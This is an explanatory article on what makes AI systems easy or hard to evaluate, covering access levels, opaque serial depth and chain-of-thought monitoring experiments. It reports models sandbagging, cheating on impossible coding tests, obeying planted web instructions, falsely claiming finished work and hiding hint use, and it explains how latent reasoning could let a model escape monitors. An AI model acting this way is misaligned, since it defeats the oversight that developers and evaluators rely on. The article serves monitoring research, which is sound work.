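# How the design of AI systems makes them easier or harder to evaluate

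## What it means for an AI system to be easy or hard to evaluate

Evaluability is how well a competent evaluator, with a given level of access, can find out what an AI system can do, what it will do, and why. Two systems can give equally good answers but differ widely in evaluability because only one leaves a readable record of how it reached them. Much of the difference comes from design: whether the system writes out its reasoning, which documents it can search, what it stores between sessions, and whether it works in one step or several.

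### What evaluators do

Evaluators may be the developer's staff, a customer, a government institute or an outside research group. Some test capability, meaning the most a system can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance, such as whether it can find a security flaw in a program. Others test behaviour, meaning what the system tends to do in ordinary use, such as whether it makes up references or oversteps its permissions to finish a task. A system may be able to do something but rarely do it, so a capability test does not show how the system usually behaves.

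An audit compares a system, and often the company behind it, with a stated standard. Monitoring takes place while the system is in use, and an investigation starts once something has gone wrong. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, mapped all three kinds of work using 25 expert interviews. Investigators start from the hardest position because they cannot choose the inputs that led to the failure and depend on whatever records survive.

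Evaluability differs from auditability in that it requires no standard to compare against; an evaluator may only want to find out what the system does. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. The paper distinguishes this from transparency (how much information about the system is available) and explainability (whether people can follow how the system reaches a decision). On this account, a company can make even an opaque model more auditable by keeping good documentation, traceable data and accessible logs.

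Monitorability, one part of evaluability, is how reliably a monitor can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell whether the system is misbehaving. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the monitor is now typically another AI model. It reviews the actions of an agent (a system that works through many steps with little human direction) and any reasoning text. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists both plain mistakes and unauthorised actions among the things a monitor should catch. A system that is easy to monitor can still be hard to evaluate in other ways, for instance if nobody can rerun it under the same conditions.

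*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses "evaluability" more broadly, for a system's capability to generate and renew enough evidence for confident decisions about running and funding it. Its rule is to take a decision D only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D), where Conf is the confidence that the evidence E supports and τ is a threshold that rises with the stakes. The paper illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model by random assignment, records each time a clinician overrules it, and keeps an audit trail. Hospital B let clinicians use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Only Hospital A can defend a confident decision to keep using the model. The example shows that evaluability can differ between two deployments of one model and is separate from the model's quality.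 The paper leaves each organisation to choose how to estimate Conf from established methods, such as Bayesian inference and structured expert judgement, and treats its own score as a concept that later work may turn into numbers.

### The parts of an AI system

The systems discussed here are built around a language model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use normally doesn't change them. The model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Each such computation runs once through all the layers of the network and is called a forward pass. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts another pass, so an answer of 300 tokens takes roughly 300 passes. The intermediate numbers inside a pass, called activations,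 are discarded within moments unless someone saves them.

Many models produce text while reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they act or answer. Each token feeds into the model's later passes, so the text works as scratch paper, and people can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends investing in monitors that read the CoT for signs of intent to misbehave, but acknowledges that they will miss some misbehaviour. The reasons written in the CoT may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason or citation reflects what produced the output.

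The scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary software around the model. It prompts the model, runs its tools and selects its next input. A tool call is model output that the scaffold treats as an instruction, such as a request to run code. In retrieval, the scaffold fetches documents from an index or the web and adds them to the model's input. Memory is information that the system stores in one session and uses in a later one. Current systems mostly store it as text, though Taylor, summarising *Loss of Oversight*, warns that future ones might store it as lists of numbers that people cannot read. A pipeline splits the work into stages with defined inputs and outputs. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outputs.

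### Four questions

An evaluator can size up any such system with four questions:

- What can I see?
- What can I set before a test?
- What can I test apart from the rest?
- What can I repeat?

Engineers have long studied seeing and setting under the names observability and controllability. Both terms come from control theory, where a system is observable if its outputs are enough to work out its internal state, and controllable if its inputs can steer that state. Hardware engineers used the terms to describe how testable a component is, and *Testability of Software Components* (Freedman, 1991) applied them to programs.

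Freedman calls a function F observable if F(a) ≠ F(b) implies a ≠ b, so that nothing except the input affects the output. F is controllable if, for every output value in its specification, some input produces that value. One of Freedman's examples of a function that isn't observable multiplies its input by a global variable, a number stored elsewhere in the program. Given 3, the function returns 0 when the variable is 0 and 6 when the variable is 2. A tester who doesn't know about the variable sees the same test give two results. Making the variable a second input, F(x, g) = x·g, fixes this because the tester can then set and record it. Freedman also noted that the altered program may differ from the one people actually run. An AI system with a memory or a constantly changing document index has a much larger hidden variable of this kind, and if an evaluator freezes the memory for a test,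 the tested system may likewise differ from the one people use.

Testing parts separately is also an old idea. *Testability*, a set of course notes from the University of British Columbia, lists "isolateability" beside the two classic properties. Reproducing a result is harder with language models than with most programs, because the software that picks each token usually does so partly at random. The same question can then get different answers even when nothing in the system has changed, so the evaluator has to run each test many times and measure how often it fails, rather than record a single pass or fail as they could for a calculator.

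"Controllability" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In engineering, it means the tester's control over the system, and more of it makes testing easier. Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is a model's ability to shape its own reasoning text on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes how to measure this ability by checking whether a model obeys instructions about the form of that text, such as writing it all in lowercase. A high score gives evaluators less reason to trust the reasoning text, because the model can shape it at will.

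### Design and access

Some design choices concern the network itself, such as how many layers it has, whether it runs the same layers several times before producing the next token (recurrent depth), and whether it reasons in text or in internal numbers that it never writes out (latent reasoning). The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning, and AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that this change would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight. Other design choices concern the scaffold, tools, document index and logs around the network. A hospital or bank that rents a model from a developer can change many of these but almost nothing inside the network.

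Access, which is separate from both, is what the owner of a system lets a particular evaluator see and do. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. They propose three levels, from AL1 (queries and outputs, with minimal information) through AL2 to AL3 (full access to the internals, with comprehensive information). Time can be the tightest limit. For example, AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

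Access to a model is usually labelled black-box, grey-box or white-box, but the labels, especially "grey-box", have no settled meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after an incident, defines these levels differently from Charnock and colleagues, who write about tests of dangerous capabilities.

| Label | Charnock and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
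|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Inputs, outputs, timing and other behaviour visible from outside |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as token probabilities or activations | Logs, prompts, document store and tool-call records, without weights or training data |
| White-box | Full internals, including gradients, and the ability to train the model further | Weights, training data and the process that produced the model |

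*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, documentation, logs and training details. It described any access deeper than black-box as highly limited in practice and dependent on the developer's discretion.

Deeper access to a model does not always improve an evaluation. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how deeply each auditor could access a target model, how many queries it got and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. But access to the hidden layers was decisive for detecting when a developer passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by four language models, the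 first step into the hidden layers mattered most, and deeper access did not always help on unfamiliar kinds of lie. These results are a lower bound on what auditors could do, since a better method might get more out of the same resources. The study also held the target's design fixed, so it does not show how far a better design could make up for poor access.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want to organise the whole field around access, because an investigator can't tell from the type of system which evidence is within reach. This seems right for someone who arrives after the failure. But a developer deciding what to build can also choose what the system records, and opening up access later doesn't help if the record was never made. Their inventory of evidence includes the assembled context window, which is all the input the model had when it answered, and they note that systems rarely keep it.

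Outsiders can sometimes learn about a system's design with very little access to it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes independently verified reports on opaque serial depth, which is roughly how much step-by-step computing a system can do without writing anything readable. Redwood suggests that interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough to check the figures without showing outsiders the architecture.

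### A running example

Suppose a company builds two versions of an assistant that answers the public's questions about drug side effects, both using the same language model. In the plain version, the question goes straight to the model, which answers from its weights. In the pipeline version, the first stage turns the question into search terms, and the second searches an index of official drug leaflets and returns a few passages. The model then drafts an answer from those passages, citing a passage after each claim. The last stage compares each claim with its cited passage before the answer goes out. Every stage logs its input, output and version number. Now suppose both versions wrongly tell a user that a certain tablet does not cause dizziness.

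With the plain version, the evaluator sees only a question and a wrong sentence. The evaluator can't tell from these whether, for example, the fact was missing from the training data or the model mixed up two drugs with similar names. The evaluator can ask the model for its reasons, but the reply may not reflect how the model produced the sentence. The pipeline's log narrows down the possible causes. It may show a misspelt drug name in the search terms, no leaflet for that drug among the results, or the right passage, with "dizziness" in it, followed by a draft that contradicts it.

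An evaluator testing the plain version can set the wording of the question, the standing instructions and the degree of randomness, but can't change what the model learned about the drug without training it further. In the pipeline, the evaluator can edit the leaflet. They can add an invented side effect to a test copy to see whether the answer follows the document, or delete the leaflet to see whether the assistant reports that it found nothing.

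The plain version has no stages to test separately, although a researcher with white-box access can study its layers. With the pipeline, an evaluator can send 500 questions to the search stage alone and count how often it finds the right leaflet, then give the model correct passages and count the errors that remain. The whole system can still fail when each part scores well, because a slightly vague passage and a slightly careless draft may do harm only in combination.

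The plain version may well be easier to test repeatedly. If the developer keeps the model's version fixed, the evaluator only has to send the same question many times. The pipeline has more parts that can change. Someone may update the index overnight or change how the search ranks its results, so that last week's failure disappears before anyone has explained it. The evaluator can repeat the run only if the company kept a copy of the index from that day.

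The pipeline's extra evidence has weaknesses. The model may answer from its weights and attach a citation that happens to fit, so that the citation supports the answer but misrepresents how the model produced it. A log is weak evidence if someone could have altered it. The evidence also helps only people who have access to it. The company that runs the pipeline can read the whole log, while the firm that trained the model can examine the weights but may never see the leaflets. A regulator who can only type questions into the public website gets an answer and some citations to look up, whereas the plain version would provide only the answer.

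## Theory: how a network's design limits unwritten reasoning

How much an evaluator can learn from a chain of thought depends partly on whether the model needed to write it to reach its answer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that allows only a fixed number of sequential steps before each token. Reasoning that takes more steps has to pass through the text.

### Steps within a pass and between passes

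A transformer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in its input, and recomputes these lists at each layer. A layer can use the hidden states from the layer below for the same token and earlier ones, but nothing from the layers above. One pass through a network of 100 layers therefore contains at most 100 updates in a row, each building on the last. A longer input adds more hidden states, which the network computes in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

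A result from a higher layer can reach a lower one only through the written token, which enters the next pass at the bottom layer. This is how a result from layer 100 can feed into layer 1.

Suppose a user lists 1,000 rearrangements of five books on a shelf and asks a model for the final order. The model can write down the order after each rearrangement, which makes each step easy. If it has to answer at once, all the work must fit into its layers. This may still be feasible, because a single pass is limited by how many rounds of operations must happen one after another, and a task with many operations sometimes needs only a few rounds. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a network that adds them in pairs, then adds the totals in pairs, and so on, finishes in ten rounds.

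### Results with and without written steps

Computer scientists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied transformers that answer in one pass and store each number with O(log n) bits of precision, where n is the number of input tokens. They proved that these transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates check whether at least, or at most, k of their inputs are 1. These gates make the circuits good at counting, but the number of steps the circuits can perform in sequence does not grow with the length of the input.

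Solving systems of linear equations, checking whether a logical formula can be true, and planning all seem to lie outside TC⁰. This depends on standard conjectures, for instance that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Anthropic's November 2026 proof that VP ≠ VNP doesn't change this. It shows that small arithmetic circuits can't compute a matrix's permanent, another problem on Merrill and Sabharwal's list of exclusions. But as Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional classes.

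Written steps lift the limit, and how far depends on their number. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that a transformer can solve with t(n) written steps, and prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

A network that writes out t steps can compute at least what a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute in t steps, and at most what such a machine can compute with roughly t cells of memory.

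| Written steps for n input tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do while reading its input once, and perhaps more |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the class P |

The bookshelf problem belongs in the third row because five books have only 120 possible orders. The lower bounds assume a slightly idealised transformer with well-chosen weights, so they show what a network could do but not what training will produce.

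In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to trained models. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. They prove that if an evaluator replaces a transformer's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on what the chain contained, the transformer's accuracy can't exceed this ceiling, however it was trained. To test this, they trained four-layer transformers on a version of the bookshelf problem with 60 possible orders, for which the ceiling is close to chance. When the models could write the running result, they got every answer right on up to 128 rearrangements. When filler replaced the running result, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Filler adds computation within each layer of the pass, but it doesn't add layers.

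These theorems concern inputs that keep growing while the network stays the same, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may solve small cases easily. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, shows that a transformer can solve the bookshelf problem if its depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length, because it can combine rearrangements in pairs, just as it would add numbers. A thousand rearrangements take about ten rounds of combining, and a 100-layer network might well have enough layers for that.

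Trained networks fall short of that but gain quickly from extra layers. Without a chain of thought, the small transformers that He and colleagues trained could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. So the fixed number of steps is a real limit, but evaluators can't tell from the theorems how long a problem must be before a particular model has to write out its reasoning.

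### When a model has to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* builds a case for reading models' reasoning on this limit. The argument has three premises:

1. A transformer can't complete a long enough series of dependent steps without writing some of them down.
2. The gravest kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying its own weights elsewhere, need a series that long.
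3. People can understand what the model writes.

If all three hold, a model that plans something serious will leave readable traces of the plan. The paper calls this reliance on readable working memory the "externalized reasoning property" and limits it to sufficiently difficult tasks.

On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only out of habit. For example, models have written in their reasoning that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. A model could probably follow a planted instruction without writing anything, so a monitor that catches this depends on the habit. The habit may not last, because training that penalises long reasoning could lead a model to skip the revealing steps, and a model that learns that someone reads its text might stop writing them down. The paper leaves open how much of the misbehaviour that monitors have caught so far was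 visible because the models needed to write out their reasoning, and how much because they did so out of habit.

The drug-information assistant only has to recall something false to say wrongly that a tablet does not cause dizziness. One forward pass is enough for that, so its architecture gives the evaluator no reason to expect an explanation in the text. An assistant that slowly steered patients towards one manufacturer while keeping its answers plausible to pharmacists would have much more to work out, so it would be more likely to need to write out its reasoning.

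The theorems support only the first premise. Planning seems to be among the problems outside TC⁰, which helps the second premise, but a particular plan may be short, or the model may have memorised it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* itself leaves open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. The third premise depends on training. Models learn from human writing and so tend to use words as people do, but nothing in the layers forces them to keep doing so.

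### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a rough way to compare designs because engineers disagree about what a layer is. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) replaces the count with a measure from circuit theory. An analyst represents the system's whole run as one circuit and marks the points people can interpret, such as the input, the output and each written token. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points that passes through no other marked point.

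For each stretch between marked points, the definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, so the result doesn't depend on how engineers wrote the program. The definition limits circuit size because a large enough lookup table could make any computation shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so analysts calculate upper bounds on depth. Each gate adds or multiplies two numbers, so summing n numbers takes a depth of about log₂ n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest of Google's open Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest.

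Designs are easier to compare when depth is counted in whole layers. A 100-layer transformer that reasons in text has a depth of 100 however many tokens it writes, because the count restarts with each token.

### Looped layers and continuous thought

In the recurrent-depth design that Geiping and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025, the output of one round through a block of layers becomes the input of the next, with no text in between. A 60-layer network run twice per token is as deep as a 120-layer network run once, so looping need not make a model unusually deep, but it lets a developer add depth without building a bigger network. The number of rounds can vary from token to token, so an evaluator needs to know both the design and the highest number of rounds used in practice. In a variant that shares stored internal results between layers at different depths, the longest path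 without text in between grows with every token.

Continuous thought lets a model reason without writing tokens. In Coconut, a design that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model feeds the hidden state from its last layer directly into its first layer as the next input. It does this at each reasoning step, then writes its answer in text. With 100 layers and 1,000 steps, the longest path without readable text is 100,000 layers.

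Each step can also pass on far more information than a token can. Gemma 3 1B, for example, chooses each token from 262,144 possibilities, which amounts to 18 bits, whereas its hidden state consists of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. Choosing a token also blocks the error signals that training sends backwards through a network. Those signals can pass through a chain of hidden states, however, and reshape each one into whatever helps the next step, whether or not people would recognise its meaning.

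| Design with 100 layers | Longest path without readable text | Depth in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | One pass | 100 |
| All layers run twice per token | Two rounds | 200 |
| Recurrent network reading 1,000 tokens | Up through the layers and across the tokens | About 1,100 |
| Continuous thought over 1,000 steps | 1,000 passes in a row | 100,000 |
| Memory that stores internal states | Longer each time the system reads, thinks and writes | No fixed limit |

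The recurrent network in the table is an older design in which each token's internal state feeds into the next token's. Some newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba, are only moderately deeper than a transformer, because a circuit can regroup their updates and compute many of them in parallel. Whether memory adds depth depends on its format. An assistant that saves its notes as text has the same depth as one without notes.

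All these figures measure how much unwritten reasoning a model could do, and a model may do much less. A looped model might still write out all the reasoning an evaluator cares about, but the evaluator would be relying on the model's tendency to do so, whereas a shallower model would have to write some of it out.

### Deciding what counts as readable

The depth of a system depends heavily on which points the analyst marks as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the analyst's judgement. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from those points alone, or considering what training rewarded at those points. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a stricter rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). A point counts as interpretable only if the model learned its outputs from material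 that people understand, developers have not added new kinds of output since, and they have not altered the model to treat those outputs as another type of data.

This rule settles some awkward cases. One recent method trains a model to reason in invented tokens with no set relation to human language. The software processes these tokens as it does text, but they don't satisfy the rule, so every reasoning step adds to the depth. Averaging several words into one input doesn't satisfy it either, because the human text the model learned from contains no such blends.

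For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth as

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the hidden state, S the number of tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82, and 100 layers give 8,200. Multiplying the input length by a thousand would add only about 10 per layer. Their gates can do more at once than Google DeepMind's, so they arrive at 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B where Brown-Cohen and colleagues had 4,490. A depth figure therefore means little unless the same method also produced the figure beside it, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers with secret designs report a multiple of some public model's depth.

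By this measure, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if training budgets keep growing fivefold a year, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year. At that rate, depth doubles every three to four years, so running all of a model's layers twice would add that much growth at once. OpenAI's chief scientist has publicly used a similar measure, putting the depth of GPT-6 Astra within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

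### Where the argument is weak

Low depth doesn't show that the text is faithful. The theorems that He and colleagues prove also hold for a chain that no person could read. An analyst can calculate Redwood's measure before training begins, so it stays the same even if training later turns the model's reasoning into gibberish. Even a legible chain, which records intermediate results, may leave out why the model computed them. A model could write down the harmless parts of a long calculation and do the harmful part within a single pass.

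Bigger models also do more in each pass. When He and colleagues erased the written reasoning of four open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (weights), the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500, and the largest solved the most. The share of problems that depended on the written reasoning stayed between 52% and 60% at every size, so in this test the larger models relied on it about as much as the smaller ones. But other researchers have trained models to fold several written steps into one pass, which reduces how much reasoning a model must write without changing its depth. Evaluators therefore also need to measure no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing any reasoning. Such tests can't begin until the model exists, and their results depend on how hard the evaluator works to draw out its best performance. Sheffield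 and colleagues see depth as a complement to them.

The measure can also raise false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, scores unusually high because each of its 61 layers runs a long number-rescaling routine twice. The routine adds 12,200 to the depth, but it handles only 16 numbers at a time and includes nothing the model learned, so it can't contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. One repair they suggest is to weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

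Measuring only the longest unread path has a more serious limitation when models work in groups. Suppose 1,000 models with 100 layers each work side by side and pass their final hidden states to one more model of the same kind. The longest unread path is only 200 layers, the same as looping a single model twice, but the last model has received 1,000 messages that no person can read. Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure, the total computing done by any set of models that exchange something other than readable text. In this example, that total would be about 1,000 times a single model's, while the depth only doubles.

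## Experiments on visible reasoning

Theory suggests that a model will write out its reasoning when a task is hard enough, but measuring how much a monitor gains from reading it requires experiments. In the basic experiment, researchers show a monitor the reasoning from a run, the actions, or both, and compare how often it reaches the right verdict. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) describes the most extensive version, which OpenAI ran with 13 evaluations in 24 environments.

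### Three types of test

To grade a monitor, experimenters need to know what the model really did, and sometimes why. Guan and colleagues establish this in three ways.

An intervention test changes one thing in the model's input and checks whether a monitor reading the model's reasoning can tell that the change influenced the answer. For example, the model gets a multiple-choice question, first alone and then with a note that a Stanford professor chose D. If the model picks D far more often with the note than without it, the note must have caused the difference, and the monitor should find some trace of it in the reasoning. In a more realistic version, the model diagnoses a patient from a set of symptoms, and the added note is the patient's own guess.

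A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few known ways. In one problem, the model must calculate the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle) from the distance it travels and its average lifetime. Physicists listed three ways to do this, one of which uses the Lorentz factor, a quantity from special relativity. A model that gets the right answer has almost certainly used one of the three, so the monitor has to find one of them in the text.

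An outcome-property test concerns a property that experimenters can establish from the result alone. In one such test, the model gets a programming task that it can complete only by cheating, for example because the time limit is unachievable. If the program passes its tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect the cheating from the model's reasoning, its actions or both.

### How the score works

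Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. The first is the share of runs flagged among those with the behaviour, and the second is the share not flagged among those without it. A monitor that flags 90% of the runs with the behaviour and does not flag 95% of the runs without it scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags runs at random with a 50% chance scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

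The product of the two rates doesn't depend on how often models misbehave, unlike many common measures. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of bad runs and passes 99% of good ones. If half of 10,000 runs are bad, 99% of its flags are correct. If only 100 are bad, it raises 99 correct flags and 99 false alarms, so half its flags are wrong even though the monitor is no worse. The product is 0.98 in both cases. A company that has to pay people to check the flags would still want to know the number of false alarms, which the product doesn't show.

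Process tests use only the true positive rate because experimenters have no reliable set of negative cases. A model that gives a wrong answer may still have chosen the right theorem and made an arithmetic error.

Intervention tests need a more elaborate calculation because, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes, experimenters generally cannot identify which outcomes an intervention caused. Suppose the model picks D in 25% of runs without the professor's line and 85% with it. The line then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the D answers, and a monitor that flags at least 71% of them gets the maximum sensitivity score. But the model might have followed the professor in 80% of runs and guessed in the rest, and then the monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get that score. The test is most informative when the model almost never gives the hinted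 answer unprompted, which is why Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions.

### What the monitors caught

GPT-5 Thinking, used as a monitor, did much better in almost every setting when given only a model's chain of thought than when given only its actions, and it generally did best with the full context. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) puts the overall scores at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. If models stopped reasoning in text, only action-only monitoring would remain, so its middling scores suggest how much evaluators would lose.

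Monitors did worse on some tests than the averages suggest. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports very low scores on a test of whether the model sides with the user when judging a personal dispute. Monitors also missed real cases of the model pretending to have finished a job after its tools failed. This fits the theory, because telling that lie takes little thought and the model doesn't need to write about it first. In the other outcome-property tests, the few misses that Guan and colleagues found seemed to come from wrong labels.

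Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Developers can usually choose how long a model reasons, so they can improve monitorability without retraining. They can also have a smaller model reason for longer to get similar ability and better monitorability. The extra computation this requires is known as the monitorability tax.

Another way to get more text is to question the model afterwards. When OpenAI asked models whether they had used the hint, or had done anything "sketchy", and showed the monitor the reasoning that followed, the monitor's scores rose, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly at first. The scores rose less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not its reasoning. Evaluators can limit this questioning to suspicious runs.

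A score also depends on the monitor, so a low score may reflect a poor monitor as well as uninformative text. Guan and colleagues give the example of reasoning written in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French. They used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have favored OpenAI's models in comparisons with other companies' models. They also had to leave out the Gemini models and newer Claude models because their makers released only summaries of the reasoning. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found that simpler classifiers trained for the task outperformed language models on six of nine tasks.

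### The April 2026 correction

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected a statistical problem in intervention tests. Each item consists of 30 runs with the intervention and 30 without. Even if the professor's line has no effect, a model might by chance pick D nine times with it and seven times without it. The original analysis kept every item with a positive difference, so it kept about half of the items with no real effect. It then penalized monitors for not detecting an influence in those items.

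The corrected method uses 18 runs from each group to decide whether an item qualifies, which requires a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors. It calculates the score from the other 12, so chance results in the first set do not affect the score. Only keeping items with large differences would not have solved the problem, because it would have favoured items where chance had exaggerated the effect.

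The correction changed the finding that monitors had appeared to get worse at detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately answers badly to hide its ability, during a large training run. Under the new method, fewer than 10% of the items qualified from about step 600 onwards, which is too few to report. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, and the apparent decline was noise. Other developers have begun to use the corrected procedure, including in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

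### When reasoning leaves out real influences

Other experiments give reason to doubt the reasoning text itself. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. In this kind of test, researchers take questions the model gets wrong and add a hint about the answer. They then measure faithfulness as the share of newly correct answers for which the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

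METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, replied in August 2025. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers a model couldn't easily guess. It also used 131 clues that ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that the model could solve only by writing out its reasoning.

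When a model needed written reasoning to understand the clue, it nearly always showed the main steps or mentioned the clue. METR found three possible exceptions in 21,272 runs. METR counted reasoning as faithful in this looser sense even if the model gave a false source for the clue. If a model wrote that it had been told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2 and add 7, a reader could still follow how it reached 23.

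METR also built a detector that was given the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs in which the model used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others, which gives a score of about 0.955 by OpenAI's method. It caught about 99% even for clues so simple that the model needed no written reasoning to use them. If a model fails to solve the problem and then jumps to the right answer, that is a sign it used a clue, even if it never mentions one. However, METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, which may also have made them write about the clues more.

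A model's written reasoning may be unfaithful and still be useful to a monitor. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, a step any reader can fill in. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the texts that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures.

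A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also miss information that affects the model's behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a study of reasoning about security flaws that found evidence inside the networks that the models represented the relevant information and that it affected their behaviour. But a monitor reading the text did no better than always guessing the more common answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a model may need its written reasoning to reach a correct answer even when the derivation in the text is wrong. Evaluators can often tolerate such gaps when checking whether a model misbehaved, but not when trying to find out why it gave an answer.

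METR's detector did well on a task where the model's failure to solve the problem was a clue. But in the Science News article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reported that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main sign of trouble. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, found the same weakness in the 23% of cheating runs that were not evident from the actions alone. A monitor that missed all of these runs but caught the rest would still catch 77% overall. Developers who report how well a monitor works should therefore give a separate figure for cases where detection depends on the reasoning.

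### Whether models can control their reasoning text

A model that could control its reasoning could make such cases more common. In March 2026, OpenAI tested how often 13 models followed instructions about their reasoning text, using more than 13,000 tasks. The models did so between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

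Larger models had somewhat more control over their visible reasoning, but the same model had less when it reasoned for longer. Further training also reduced control. One open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time, though it couldn't explain why the scores were so low or predict whether they would stay low. By December 2026, AISI was reporting that several properties that make systems monitorable had begun to weaken.

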